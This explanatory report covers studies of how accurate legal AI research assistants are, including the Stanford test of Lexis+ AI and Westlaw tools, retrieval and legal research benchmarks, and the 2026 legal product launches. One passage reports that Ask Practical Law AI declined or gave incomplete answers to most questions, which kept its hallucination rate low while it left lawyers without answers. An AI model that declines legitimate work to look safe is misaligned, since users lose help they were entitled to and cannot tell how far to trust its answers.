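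*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) used PrivaCI-Bench cases to test whether a model could name the articles that an event violates. Qwen2.5-7B gets almost nine out of ten GDPR verdicts right, but its F1 score for naming the violated articles was only 43.5%. It found 73% of them but also named many others. By a rough calculation, fewer than a third of the articles it named were correct, so a company that relied on its list would mostly be fixing things that were not wrong.

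Kim and colleagues improved the score to 61% by having GPT-5 translate each article into a small program, with separate conditions for whether the article applies and whether the company complies. The model then answers factual questions about who did what, when and where. In one Korean case, an organisation notified people of a data breach soon after receiving the results of an investigation. GPT-5 on its own misjudged the legal basis. The program identified a violation because the duty to notify without delay had begun four months earlier, when the police reported the breach. The researchers caution that their automatic checks don't guarantee the code preserves the law's meaning.

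Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) compared verdicts and reasoning more directly in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave GPT-5.4 the facts of recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model's accuracy was 77% to 82%, depending on the instructions. Always answering "violation" would have scored 77%. Three law students rated how thoroughly the model reasoned, and their ratings barely correlated with whether its verdict was right (r = 0.08).

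Raina and colleagues also gave the model vetted help. The average rating rose from 3.95 to 4.22 out of 5 with the Court's own guide to the relevant case law, and to 4.45 with a legal expert's step-by-step instructions. In both conditions, the model reached one fewer correct verdict than it did without help.

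## The Stanford test of Lexis and Westlaw assistants

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. Their libraries hold court decisions, statutes, regulations and commentary by their staff lawyers. In late 2023 both companies launched chat assistants that search these libraries and answer from what they find. A New York lawyer had recently faced sanctions for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, and the publishers presented their libraries as the remedy.

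In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested whether using vetted legal sources stops AI assistants from hallucinating. In spring 2024, they put 202 legal questions to three of these assistants and marked every answer by hand. Two of the assistants hallucinated on 17% of the questions, and the third on 33%.

### What "hallucination-free" meant

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content in Westlaw, and one of its executives claimed in February 2024 that retrieval reduced them "to nearly zero". Neither company published evidence for these claims.

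The companies also used the word "hallucination" differently. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false. LexisNexis promises only that the linked document exists and that the user can open it. As Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool could keep that promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation.

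The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It named a real 2010 case from Virginia and gave a working link, but another judge wrote the opinion, and hardly anyone has cited it.

### Three tools and 202 questions

LexisNexis says Lexis+ AI can use its entire collection, including cases, statutes, treatises and practical guidance. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, as well as Westlaw's own summaries of the points of law in each case. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, has the narrowest and most thoroughly vetted library of the three. It searches only editorial content, made up of more than 90,000 practice guides and other resources that over 650 lawyers write and maintain.

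| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Can a private litigant in the Eighth Circuit sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
| False premise | 22 | Which case says a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in this 1994 case? |

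The researchers preregistered the study by filing their questions and plan with an independent registry before running the test, so they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They reworded a few questions later, but leaving those out lowers the hallucination rates by only one to four percentage points.

For comparison, the Stanford researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without giving it any documents to consult. They told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", but gave the publishers' tools only the questions. This instruction may have encouraged GPT-4 to guess, so the comparison probably makes the legal tools look slightly better than it should.

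### How the researchers marked an answer

| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accurate | Everything in the answer is true, and the cited sources support its main points |
| Incomplete | The tool declined, gave irrelevant information, or gave a correct answer without citing support |
| Hallucinated | The answer contains a false statement, or cites a source that does not support it |

In the test's marking, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contains a single false statement, even one that hardly matters. An answer that deals with only part of the question can still count as accurate.

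A cited source also has to be law that applies to the question. A tool that faithfully quotes an overruled decision therefore fails.

Three people shared the marking. A fourth then marked a sample of 48 answers, using only the written instructions, and reached the same result on 41 of them (85.4%). Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

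The markers agreed on 85.4% of answers. Their kappa was 0.77, which is good for a legal task and implies a chance agreement of about 37%: (0.854 − 0.365) / (1 − 0.365) = 0.77. A different marker could have put roughly one answer in seven into a different category, so small differences between the tools mean little.

### The results, and why declining looks safe

The last column of this table leaves out the incomplete answers. It follows from the published counts.

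| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no documents | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI clearly answered more questions accurately. Westlaw's tool answered 85 of the 202 questions accurately and GPT-4 answered 98, though with that number of questions the difference could be due to chance.

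Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI have the same overall hallucination rate, but they aren't equally safe. Ask Practical Law AI gave no complete answer to almost two thirds of the questions, which kept its hallucination rate down. When it did give a complete answer, it was wrong nearly half the time, about as often as GPT-4. Of the 19 questions on which federal appeals courts disagree, it answered one accurately, hallucinated on seven and gave incomplete answers to 11.

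An assistant should decline to answer when its library has nothing on the subject, and practice guides seldom name the author of a particular opinion. A lawyer would much rather have no answer than a false one. But the lawyer can't judge from a low hallucination rate how far to trust the answers the assistant does give.

The number of hallucinations on each type of question shows what the libraries were good for.

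| Type of question | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Ask Practical Law AI | Westlaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 34 | 16 | 11 | 27 |
| Specific to a place or time (70) | 34 | 13 | 18 | 29 |
| False premise (22) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Factual recall (30) | 17 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A legal library helps most clearly with questions of factual recall. GPT-4 made up names, dates or citations for more than half of these questions, while Lexis+ AI got one wrong. The library contains such facts in plain text, and a tool that searches it can report when it doesn't find them.

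The benefit is much smaller, and sometimes absent, when an answer requires interpretation. On 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the fair use factors, GPT-4 hallucinated once, Lexis+ AI never, and Westlaw's tool nine times. GPT-4 had presumably seen these rules many times in training, so it had little need to look them up.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, so they had more chances to include a false statement. Das and colleagues found that most hallucinations in the legal retrieval systems they tested were isolated claims in otherwise sound answers. If the risk depended only on length, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at 350 words. Westlaw's rate was 44%, so length probably explains less than half of the gap.

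### Where the errors came from

Magesh and colleagues compared the wrong answers with the documents each tool had retrieved and estimated how often each cause of error contributed. A wrong answer can have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Authority that does not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
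| Faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The assistants sometimes retrieved the wrong sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns criminal defendants who were mistaken about the facts, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but unrelated term. When they asked Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, it retrieved guides to dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases. The answer depended on the law of negligence, which a lawyer would have identified as the relevant law before searching.

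Until 2022, American courts used an "undue burden" test to decide whether a state's restrictions on abortion were constitutional. Ask Practical Law AI described the test as current law and cited three practice guides that Thomson Reuters' lawyers had kept up to date. All three guides discussed the Supreme Court's decision to abandon the test, and one had "the Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

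Deleting overruled decisions from the library wouldn't solve this. Lexis+ AI cited *People v. Lopez* in support of a Californian rule that let police search a car for a driver's identity documents. It presented the rule as good law, but *Lopez* is the decision that overturned it. A library has to include *Lopez*, and the judges had to describe the old rule to overturn it.

Both publishers mark decisions that are no longer reliable, but each mark applies to a whole decision. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI took the undue burden test from a valid case that discussed it and carried a positive symbol. Westlaw's red flag means that a decision is bad law on at least one point, but the reader has to find out which.

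The flags may have made some errors harder to spot. Several times, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out flagged cases, which would give the reader the overruled rule without the warning.

Lexis+ AI gave tax court deadlines in response to a question about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule. Westlaw's tool generated the false claim that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law. No state court can do that, and the Nebraska decision doesn't mention the US Supreme Court case.

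The tools mostly handled questions with false premises well. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for a case showing that government negligence can violate the right to due process, it correctly explained that negligence is not enough. GPT-4 also did well, so the tools' success probably comes from their underlying models rather than their legal libraries.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, describes a question about why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, although she had joined the majority. Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and attributed her dissent to her views on international copyright. A lawyer would easily spot this error, but someone without legal training might miss a less obvious one.

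Westlaw's tool misstated the holdings of two cases, meaning what the courts decided. It reported that the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got part of the money back, when the Court had held the opposite. In the other case, the company behind the online game Second Life had announced that it would recognise players' rights in what they created. The tool presented the court's description of this announcement as its ruling.

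Ask Practical Law AI made a similar mistake with a guide to firearms law. It answered that a court in the Fifth Circuit can bar someone under a domestic violence restraining order from buying a gun, but according to the guide, the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on gun possession by people under such orders. The Supreme Court upheld the ban in June 2024, about two months after the test, so the same answer would be much closer to the truth today.

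### Why genuine sources did not prevent these errors

In almost all of these examples, the cited document is genuine, and a lawyer checking the library would have had no reason to remove it. The mistakes happened when the tool chose or interpreted a document. Even a paragraph that Westlaw's tool wrongly attributed to the federal bankruptcy rules seems to come from a real 1996 court decision.

Court decisions are particularly easy to misread because they contain much besides the holding. A judge sets out the facts, both sides' arguments and the lower court's reasoning, and often rejects most of it, so many sentences in a genuine decision do not state the law.

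Lawyer-written practice guides did not make Ask Practical Law AI safe, although they should help by separating a case's holding from the rest of the opinion. Faulty reasoning contributed to about half of the tool's hallucinations, and its complete answers were no more reliable than Westlaw's. This isn't a clean comparison of commentary with primary law, because the two tools answered different questions and may have worked differently in other ways.

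### Failing to find the law and failing to apply it

The publishers' tools list the documents they retrieved but do not show which passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues therefore couldn't always tell whether the search or the model caused an error. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) separates these two sources of error by giving a model the same questions with no passage, with a passage found by a search program, and with the correct passage.

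The questions come in two sets. The first has about 3,000 multiple-choice questions from American bar exams, which lawyers must pass to practise. Each describes an invented situation and offers four answers. The correct passages come from an answer key or a law student who spent months looking for them. The second set has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about housing law in individual states, with statutes that legal researchers identified as relevant.

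| Questions | Model | No passage | Retrieved passage | Correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | Llama 3 8B | 37.8% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Bar exam | GPT-4o-mini | 49.7% | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| Bar exam | Llama 3 70B | 52.2% | not tested | 68.8% |
| Housing | Llama 3 8B | 58.8% | 69.0% | 75.3% |
| Housing | GPT-4o-mini | 48.2% | 71.7% | 78.0% |

On the bar exam, retrieval raised GPT-4o-mini's score by half a point. Even the best method for searching the collection of about 900,000 passages placed the correct one in its top ten results for only 18% of the questions. As in the GDPR cases, descriptions of events share few words with the rules that apply to them. The average similarity in wording between a question and its correct passage was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for a standard set of everyday search questions.

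Retrieval helped far more with housing law, where GPT-4o-mini did no better than chance without it. These questions are short and directly about a rule, and the program searched only the statutes of the right state. The best retrieval method put at least one relevant statute in the top ten results for 69% of the questions.

Even when given the correct passage, GPT-4o-mini got 37% of the bar exam questions and 22% of the housing questions wrong. Replacing the retrieved passage with the correct one would have fixed only about a quarter of its mistakes in each set.

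That figure may exaggerate the model's difficulty in applying the law, because some questions depend on more than one statute, so a single "correct" passage may be incomplete. The models are also small and date from 2024. With the correct passage, the larger Llama model did much better than the smaller one, which suggests that stronger models make better use of the passages they are given.

Zheng and colleagues improved the search by having GPT-3.5 name the legal issue and the likely rules, then adding this text to the query. With keyword search, this raised the share of bar exam questions with the correct passage in the top ten results from 5% to 11%. The added text can help even when it misstates the law. For a question about a newspaper that printed true but private facts about a woman's birth, GPT-3.5 suggested that truth might be a defence, which it is not, according to the correct passage.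 But the text also named the right kind of claim, "public disclosure of private facts", which is the phrase needed to find the passage.

*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) offers newer evidence from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. It concludes that a good search model trained for law can improve retrieval so much that the answering model becomes the weak point. Better search therefore seems worthwhile, but it does not stop the answering model from misreading holdings.

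### What the publishers replied

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI is not meant for researching primary law and the researchers should have used Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The researchers replied that they had asked for access three times and the company had refused. Thomson Reuters granted access after the results came out, and the researchers added the Westlaw tool within days. The 2024 preprint of *Hallucination-Free?* includes both Thomson Reuters tools.

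The objection was partly fair. Ask Practical Law AI had no realistic chance of answering many of the questions, and Westlaw's tool gave more than twice as many accurate answers. But Westlaw's tool also hallucinated almost twice as often, so testing the product Thomson Reuters preferred weakened the company's claim about avoiding hallucinations. Thomson Reuters had also marketed Practical Law as a source of accurate answers "across all major practice areas".

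The names added to the confusion. Both tools run on the Westlaw platform, and several law school library guides describe Ask Practical Law AI as a Westlaw product.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own tests put the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90% for the way customers use it. This could be true even if the Stanford results are right, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and don't claim that their error rates apply to everyday use. Only the publishers know what their customers ask, so they could best settle the matter by publishing a representative sample of questions, with the answers and how they marked them.

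LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI around the time the test ended. The company said, "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This claim is more modest than the original advertising suggested, and a tool could meet it while still misreading the cases it links to.

### Newer products and the courts

These results describe products from spring 2024. Lexis+ AI was already changing during the test, and in August 2025 Thomson Reuters launched CoCounsel Legal, which can carry out longer research tasks. Later studies compare newer legal tools with general-purpose models, but no one seems to have repeated the Stanford test on the newer tools. Someone could repeat it, since the researchers published half of the questions. They withheld the rest so that developers couldn't train on them, but this precaution is imperfect because all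 202 questions were already entered into the legal publishers' systems during the test.

The newer tools probably make fewer reading errors because their models are better. In the tests by Das and colleagues, systems built on Llama 3 8B hallucinated in up to nearly half of their answers, while the most reliable system used GPT-5. But a newer model doesn't help when the search misses a document.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a federal case in California, a lawyer used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to outline a brief. Colleagues turned the outline into the final text without checking the citations. In May 2025, a court-appointed official found that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong and that at least two of the cited decisions did not exist. He ordered the law firms to pay about $31,000. The invented cases may well have come from Gemini, but his order does not establish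 which tool produced them.

A federal appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *United States v. Farris* in April 2026. *“Hallucinations” by West's CoCounsel?* (Berman, 2026) reports that the judges suspected a lawyer had used AI when they saw that the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found "three problematic citations". The file name is good evidence that CoCounsel produced at least a draft, but it doesn't prove that the tool wrote those citations, because the lawyer could have added them later or also used another program.

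We can't tell from such cases how often the tools fail, because nobody counts the briefs without mistakes and lawyers rarely record which program wrote which sentence. Courts are also much more likely to notice an invented case than a misread one, because a clerk can discover in seconds that a decision doesn't exist but has to read a real one to see that it holds the opposite of what the brief claims. The errors that Magesh and colleagues found most often in Westlaw's tool are therefore among the least likely to lead to sanctions.

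Thomson Reuters now says AI errors in court filings are "easily avoidable" if lawyers understand how the tools work and verify everything before filing. That is sound advice, but checking every statement and citation uses up much of the time the tool saves. Magesh and colleagues suggest using these assistants as a first step in research. A search by meaning can find useful cases that a keyword search would miss, and a lawyer who then reads those cases doesn't have to rely on the assistant's summary.

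## Legal research tools compared with general-purpose models

The Stanford researchers compared the publishers' tools with GPT-4 answering without looking up sources. General-purpose models can now search the web and work through a problem before answering, so GPT-4's 43% hallucination rate is no longer a useful estimate of how often a lawyer would get hallucinated answers from one without a legal library. The legal tools' lead is much smaller in later comparisons with stronger general-purpose models.

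### Six assignments, with and without a library

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) reports a randomised trial in which law students worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, an assistant that searches a legal library and answers from what it finds. o1-preview was one of the first models to reason at length before answering, but it could not look anything up.

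The preprint covered 127 students from two law schools, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). Clio, which now owns Vincent AI, gives 137 for the journal version in *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* According to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, each student completed six assignments, two in each condition. They wrote a client email, a memo for a partner, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate, an analysis of a complaint, and a persuasive letter about a covenant not to compete. The graders didn't know which condition a submission came from.

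Both tools improved the quality of the work in four of the six assignments. For o1-preview, the improvement ranged from 10% to 28%, according to a summary of the preprint on the news aggregator Best of AI. The productivity gains below come from the same summary. The hallucination counts come from the preprint, as quoted in *Ready for Primetime*, a page by vLex, which owned Vincent AI at the time.

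| Condition | Productivity gain over no AI | Hallucinations in finished work |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 4 |
| o1-preview | 34% to 140% | 11 |
| Vincent AI | 38% to 115% | 3 |

The journal article reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks. If quality stays the same, a 100% gain means finishing in half the time. The tools did particularly well on complex work such as the persuasive letter and less well on transactional work such as drafting agreements.

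The hallucination counts are small. With 127 students, there were 254 assignments per condition, so even o1-preview's total of 11 is about one for every 23 assignments. If both tools were equally prone to hallucination, chance would split 14 errors at least as unevenly as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. Vincent AI had only one fewer error than students working without AI, a difference too small to be meaningful. Students could also correct a tool's mistakes before handing in their work, so the counts don't show how often each tool hallucinated.

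The trial can't show how much of the difference between the tools came from Vincent AI's library, because Vincent AI also has its own legal prompts and workflows and probably ran on a different underlying model. Isolating the library's effect would have required another group of students to use Vincent AI with the library switched off. Schwarcz and colleagues found that o1-preview improved the depth of students' analysis, while Vincent AI avoided adding hallucinations. They suggest that a tool combining the two approaches could do better, but the trial didn't test one. vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access but did not fund the research.

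### Equal accuracy, better citations

By the following summer, ChatGPT could search the web, which made for a fairer comparison. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the American AI evaluation company Vals AI, compares it with three legal research tools: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed 200 questions about American law, along with reference answers and the sources an answer should cite. Lawyers at another firm answered the same questions and could use any resource except generative AI.

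Other lawyers and law librarians then scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each answer.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | The law is correct, and any omissions are minor |
| Authority of sources | 40% | The answer cites the sources in the reference answer, with at most minor errors of form |
| Presentation | 10% | The answer is clear enough to share with a client immediately |

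The three legal tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy and averaged 80%, the same as ChatGPT. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release from Alexi. The legal tools averaged six points more than ChatGPT on authority. Authority counts for 40% of the total, so that advantage adds only 2.4 points to the overall score, and all four AI products finished between 74% and 78%.

Evaluators gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, so a score of 80% means an average of 2.4 points, not that 80% of the answers were right. A tool could get that score with flawless answers to 40% of the questions and minor errors in all the rest.

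Two tools can be equally accurate but differ in authority, because an answer can state the law correctly without citing it. When asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance, ChatGPT correctly named the two states with such a law in force but cited only an article on the subject. The article may well support the answer, so ChatGPT could pass a test of citation support, but it would still lose marks for authority because a lawyer needs the statute.

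Suppose two answers both get full marks for accuracy and presentation. One cites the right statute and scores 100%. The other gets one point out of three for authority and scores 50 + 13.3 + 10 = 73.3%. A lawyer checking the first answer can open the statute straight away, but has to find it when checking the second. Someone who only wants to know the rule may not notice a difference.

The legal tools did worse than ChatGPT on the hospital question because none of them found all the relevant states. But when asked for the 2025–2026 limits on political donations, all three gave the right answer, while ChatGPT suggested checking the election commission's website.

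On average, ChatGPT was more accurate than the legal tools in five of the ten question types and tied with them in one. It beat them on authority in only one type, questions that required the latest guidance. Vals AI notes that legal tools often search only their own databases. This excludes unreliable websites, but also new guidance that hasn't been added yet.

The lawyers' lower score partly reflects how they write. On whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over nonprofits, they gave a short answer without the detailed exceptions and scored 18%, compared with 80% to 100% for the AI products. But on a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products scored 3% to 80%. The lawyers recognised that the question was about selling securities. Several of the AI answers discussed real estate instead, and access to the right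 statute is little help when a tool misreads the question in this way.

### Who was missing from the comparison

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters do not appear in Vals AI's results. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders are absent. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part and then kept its results private. If companies tend to withdraw after a poor result, the published scores make legal tools as a group look better than they are.

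The three remaining companies also have much less editorial content than the big publishers. The study therefore shows that giving a strong model a searchable database of mostly public law improves its citations, but it can't show what adding 90,000 practice guides would do.

Each question also came with an instruction such as "Search California primary law", which made the search easier because the tools didn't have to work out which state's law applied. Vals AI acknowledges this and discloses that at least one participating company is its customer.

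### When every point has to be right

In *Legal Research Bench*, Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter test they built at Vals AI. Practising lawyers wrote its 413 questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question has a rubric with about nine required points on average. Under all-pass scoring, an answer counts as correct only if it includes every required point and its citations check out.

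All-pass scores are low even for good models because a small chance of error on each point accumulates across all of them. A model that gets each of nine points right 94% of the time, independently of the others, will get all nine right only 57% of the time (0.94⁹ ≈ 0.57).

The models could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, for up to three hours per question. The best of the 13 models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of the questions fully correctly. With partial credit, it scored 85.4%.

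One sample question concerns a Virginia haulage company that leased two refrigerated trailers. The cooling failed, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the company stopped paying the firm that had financed the lease. Virginia's rules on finance leases require the company to keep paying. Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 both failed the question. Claude cited eight genuine authorities but missed one required point. Kimi made 174 searches and other tool calls and included every required point, but cited no authority.

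Missing or wrong content caused far more failures than bad citations did. Only 4.3% of all answers, or about 6% of the failures, contained every required point but failed the citation check. In 41% of the failures, the model missed at least one of the most important points. A library that guaranteed genuine citations would have fixed only a small share of the failures, although better documents might also have helped the models find the missing content.

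Drozdov and colleagues also ran the models without tools, and the average score fell by 22.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 42.9% to 8.7%. Part of this drop probably reflects the citation check, since a model without search has to produce web addresses from memory. But Claude's partial-credit score also fell, to 63.0%, so the content of its answers got worse. Even a strong model evidently needs to look up the law, though these results don't show that it needs a paid library.

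Newer models do better. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses 208 of the questions, which the company keeps private. These are some of the scores from 5 November 2026:

| Model | Fully correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.8% | $8.74 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.3% | $0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | $6.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | $23.06 |
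| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.1% | $21.61 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | $10.58 |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads by one question, so the top four are effectively level. Prices vary much more, and Claude Fable 5.1 costs almost 40 times as much per question as Muse Spark 1.3 Max.

The average score across all 91 models on the leaderboard varies by area of law, from 48.8% in health law to 15.9% in family law. Models also do worse when they have to reconcile several authorities, for example when courts disagree. A publisher's commentary might help, because its lawyers have often compared the decisions already. In the Stanford test, though, Ask Practical Law AI had such commentary and still did very badly when federal appeals courts disagreed.

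Questions about whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average for models using the open web and a free database. This is a surprisingly good result, because publishers have long charged for tools that flag overruled decisions. But the test questions ask explicitly about a rule's validity or history. In practice, a lawyer may not know that a rule has changed, and the model then has to check without being asked.

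### Connecting a chatbot to a law library

Lawyers can now use a general-purpose model together with a publisher's library. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, in that order, launched legal versions of their assistants, all of which can connect to products from legal technology companies.

OpenAI launched Astra for Law on 17 September. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*, calls it a configuration of GPT-6, which suggests that OpenAI mainly changed the instructions and tools around an existing model. The launch included 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal technology companies. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, asked OpenAI for the full list and got no answer, so he began compiling one. His list includes CourtListener and Descrybe, which offers American primary law in a form designed for AI. Vincent,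 the tool from the student trial, now has a plugin for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Microsoft followed on 15 October with Copilot for Legal. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal* that the product has more than 20 "skills", such as reviewing a contract in Word or tracking deadlines across many agreements. Its partners for legal research include Bloomberg Law, Trellis and Descrybe. LexisNexis had already brought its assistant, Protégé, into Microsoft 365 Copilot in June (LexisNexis, 2026).

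These connections are a form of retrieval in which the library stays with the publisher. A typical one works like this:

1. The publisher runs a server that offers a few functions, such as searching for cases or opening a document, and describes each one in plain language.
2. The lawyer signs in, usually through a paid subscription. The assistant adds the descriptions to the model's instructions.
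3. When the lawyer asks a question, the model can request a search and supply the search terms.
4. The publisher's server searches its library and sends back passages or whole documents, with links.
5. The model reads them, searches again if necessary, and writes an answer.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A publisher that follows it can offer the same server to several assistants. The model's developer doesn't need a copy of the library.

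If a lawyer asks whether a noncompete agreement is enforceable against a former employee in Minnesota, the answer depends on when the employee signed it, because the state bans those signed on or after 1 July 2023. A legal library connected to the model can supply the statute and its effective date. The model still has to run the right search, take the effective date into account and check when the employee signed. The library doesn't help if the model answers from its training data instead of searching.

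Some connectors give a model access to another AI assistant as well as to documents. ABA Journal's *Anthropic launches Claude for Legal, expands generative AI offerings for lawyers* reports that Claude can connect to Westlaw, Practical Law and CoCounsel Legal, Thomson Reuters' own assistant. If Claude sends CoCounsel a query, it presumably receives an answer written by another model. An error could then come from either model, which would make it harder for the lawyer to trace.

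Much of what Copilot for Legal does involves no publisher. When a firm drafts a contract, Copilot can start from precedents that the firm has approved and stored in its own files. These are also vetted sources, and they may be more useful for a routine contract than anything in Westlaw because they reflect what the firm's lawyers want.

### Little evidence about the new products

Microsoft reports that more than 1,800 people used Legal Agent, the contract tool that became part of Copilot for Legal, in a six-month trial. They generated nearly 100,000 edits with it and kept about seven in ten. In Microsoft's internal evaluations, the edits scored over 90% for fluency, over 95% for conciseness and over 85% for relevance.

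None of these figures measures whether an edit was legally correct. A lawyer may keep a fluent, concise and relevant sentence that gives away a client's right to sue. The figures cover only contract editing, so they don't measure the quality of research through Bloomberg Law or any other connected library. Ambrogi notes that Microsoft released no results from an independent legal benchmark.

Neither Astra for Law nor the publishers' assistants are on Vals AI's leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, the general-purpose model with the closest name, scored 39.4%, well below OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. But Vals AI gave it the same tools as every other model, without OpenAI's legal instructions or any paid library, so Astra for Law could score much higher. Buyers have no published score for Astra for Law.

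### The publishers' case, and the case against it

*Beyond Answers* (Colbert, 2025) argues that the next advance in legal technology will come from context rather than bigger models. Colbert, an executive at Thomson Reuters, expects the best products to be agents that reason over trusted data and "prove their work". LexisNexis' *The Power of Agentic AI for Legal Work* also argues that a capable model needs authoritative sources and a check on every citation.

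The publishers no longer claim to have a better general model than the AI companies. Thomson Reuters (2026) built the new version of CoCounsel Legal with Anthropic's software for making agents, and presents its advantage as having Westlaw and Practical Law built in, so that it "doesn't reason from the web". The company also sells Deep Research Verify, which it says checks whether a cited source supports a particular legal claim. This addresses a weakness of the older tools, which often cited genuine cases for things the courts never decided. The checker's error rate matters a great deal, because a lawyer who trusts it may stop reading the cases.

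The 2025 study from Vals AI supports the publishers on citations. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, also offers some evidence that the open web isn't enough for difficult research. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw bench* describes American case-law problems that leading models cannot solve even with web search. However, Harvey chose these problems because models failed them, so they don't show how common such problems are. The failures also don't prove that a better library would help, because the model may have found the right case and misread it.

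The opposing view is that the legal library is valuable but the specialised assistant built around it may not be. Thomson Reuters tested its own model with Westlaw against general-purpose models with web search, and its model did better. LawSites' *Thomson Reuters Says Its Homegrown AI Model Now Rivals the Frontier Labs* (2026) calls this unsurprising, because any model should do better with Westlaw than with the open web. On this view, a law firm could connect whichever model is best to the library and do without the publisher's assistant.

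This argument seems right about that test, but the library is no less important. The argument also assumes that an outside model can search as well through a connector as the publisher's own product can, which no one seems to have tested independently. A publisher has a reason to keep its best search functions for its own assistant.

Equal access to legal sources would still leave the harder errors. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini still made most of its mistakes when given the correct passage. Current models are much better at interpreting text, so lack of access to a legal library may now account for a larger share of the remaining mistakes. That share may instead be smaller if the models have also become better at searching the open web.

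Publishers could test fairly cheaply whether their own libraries improve a model's score. The software that runs Legal Research Bench is public, and Vals AI licenses 200 of the questions. LexisNexis, for example, could run one model on them twice, once with the free sources and once with its own library, and publish both scores.

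## Thomson: a model trained on Westlaw and Practical Law

Since August 2026, Thomson Reuters has run part of its assistant, CoCounsel Legal, on Thomson, a language model it trained on its own content. The model's first use is reviewing large batches of documents.

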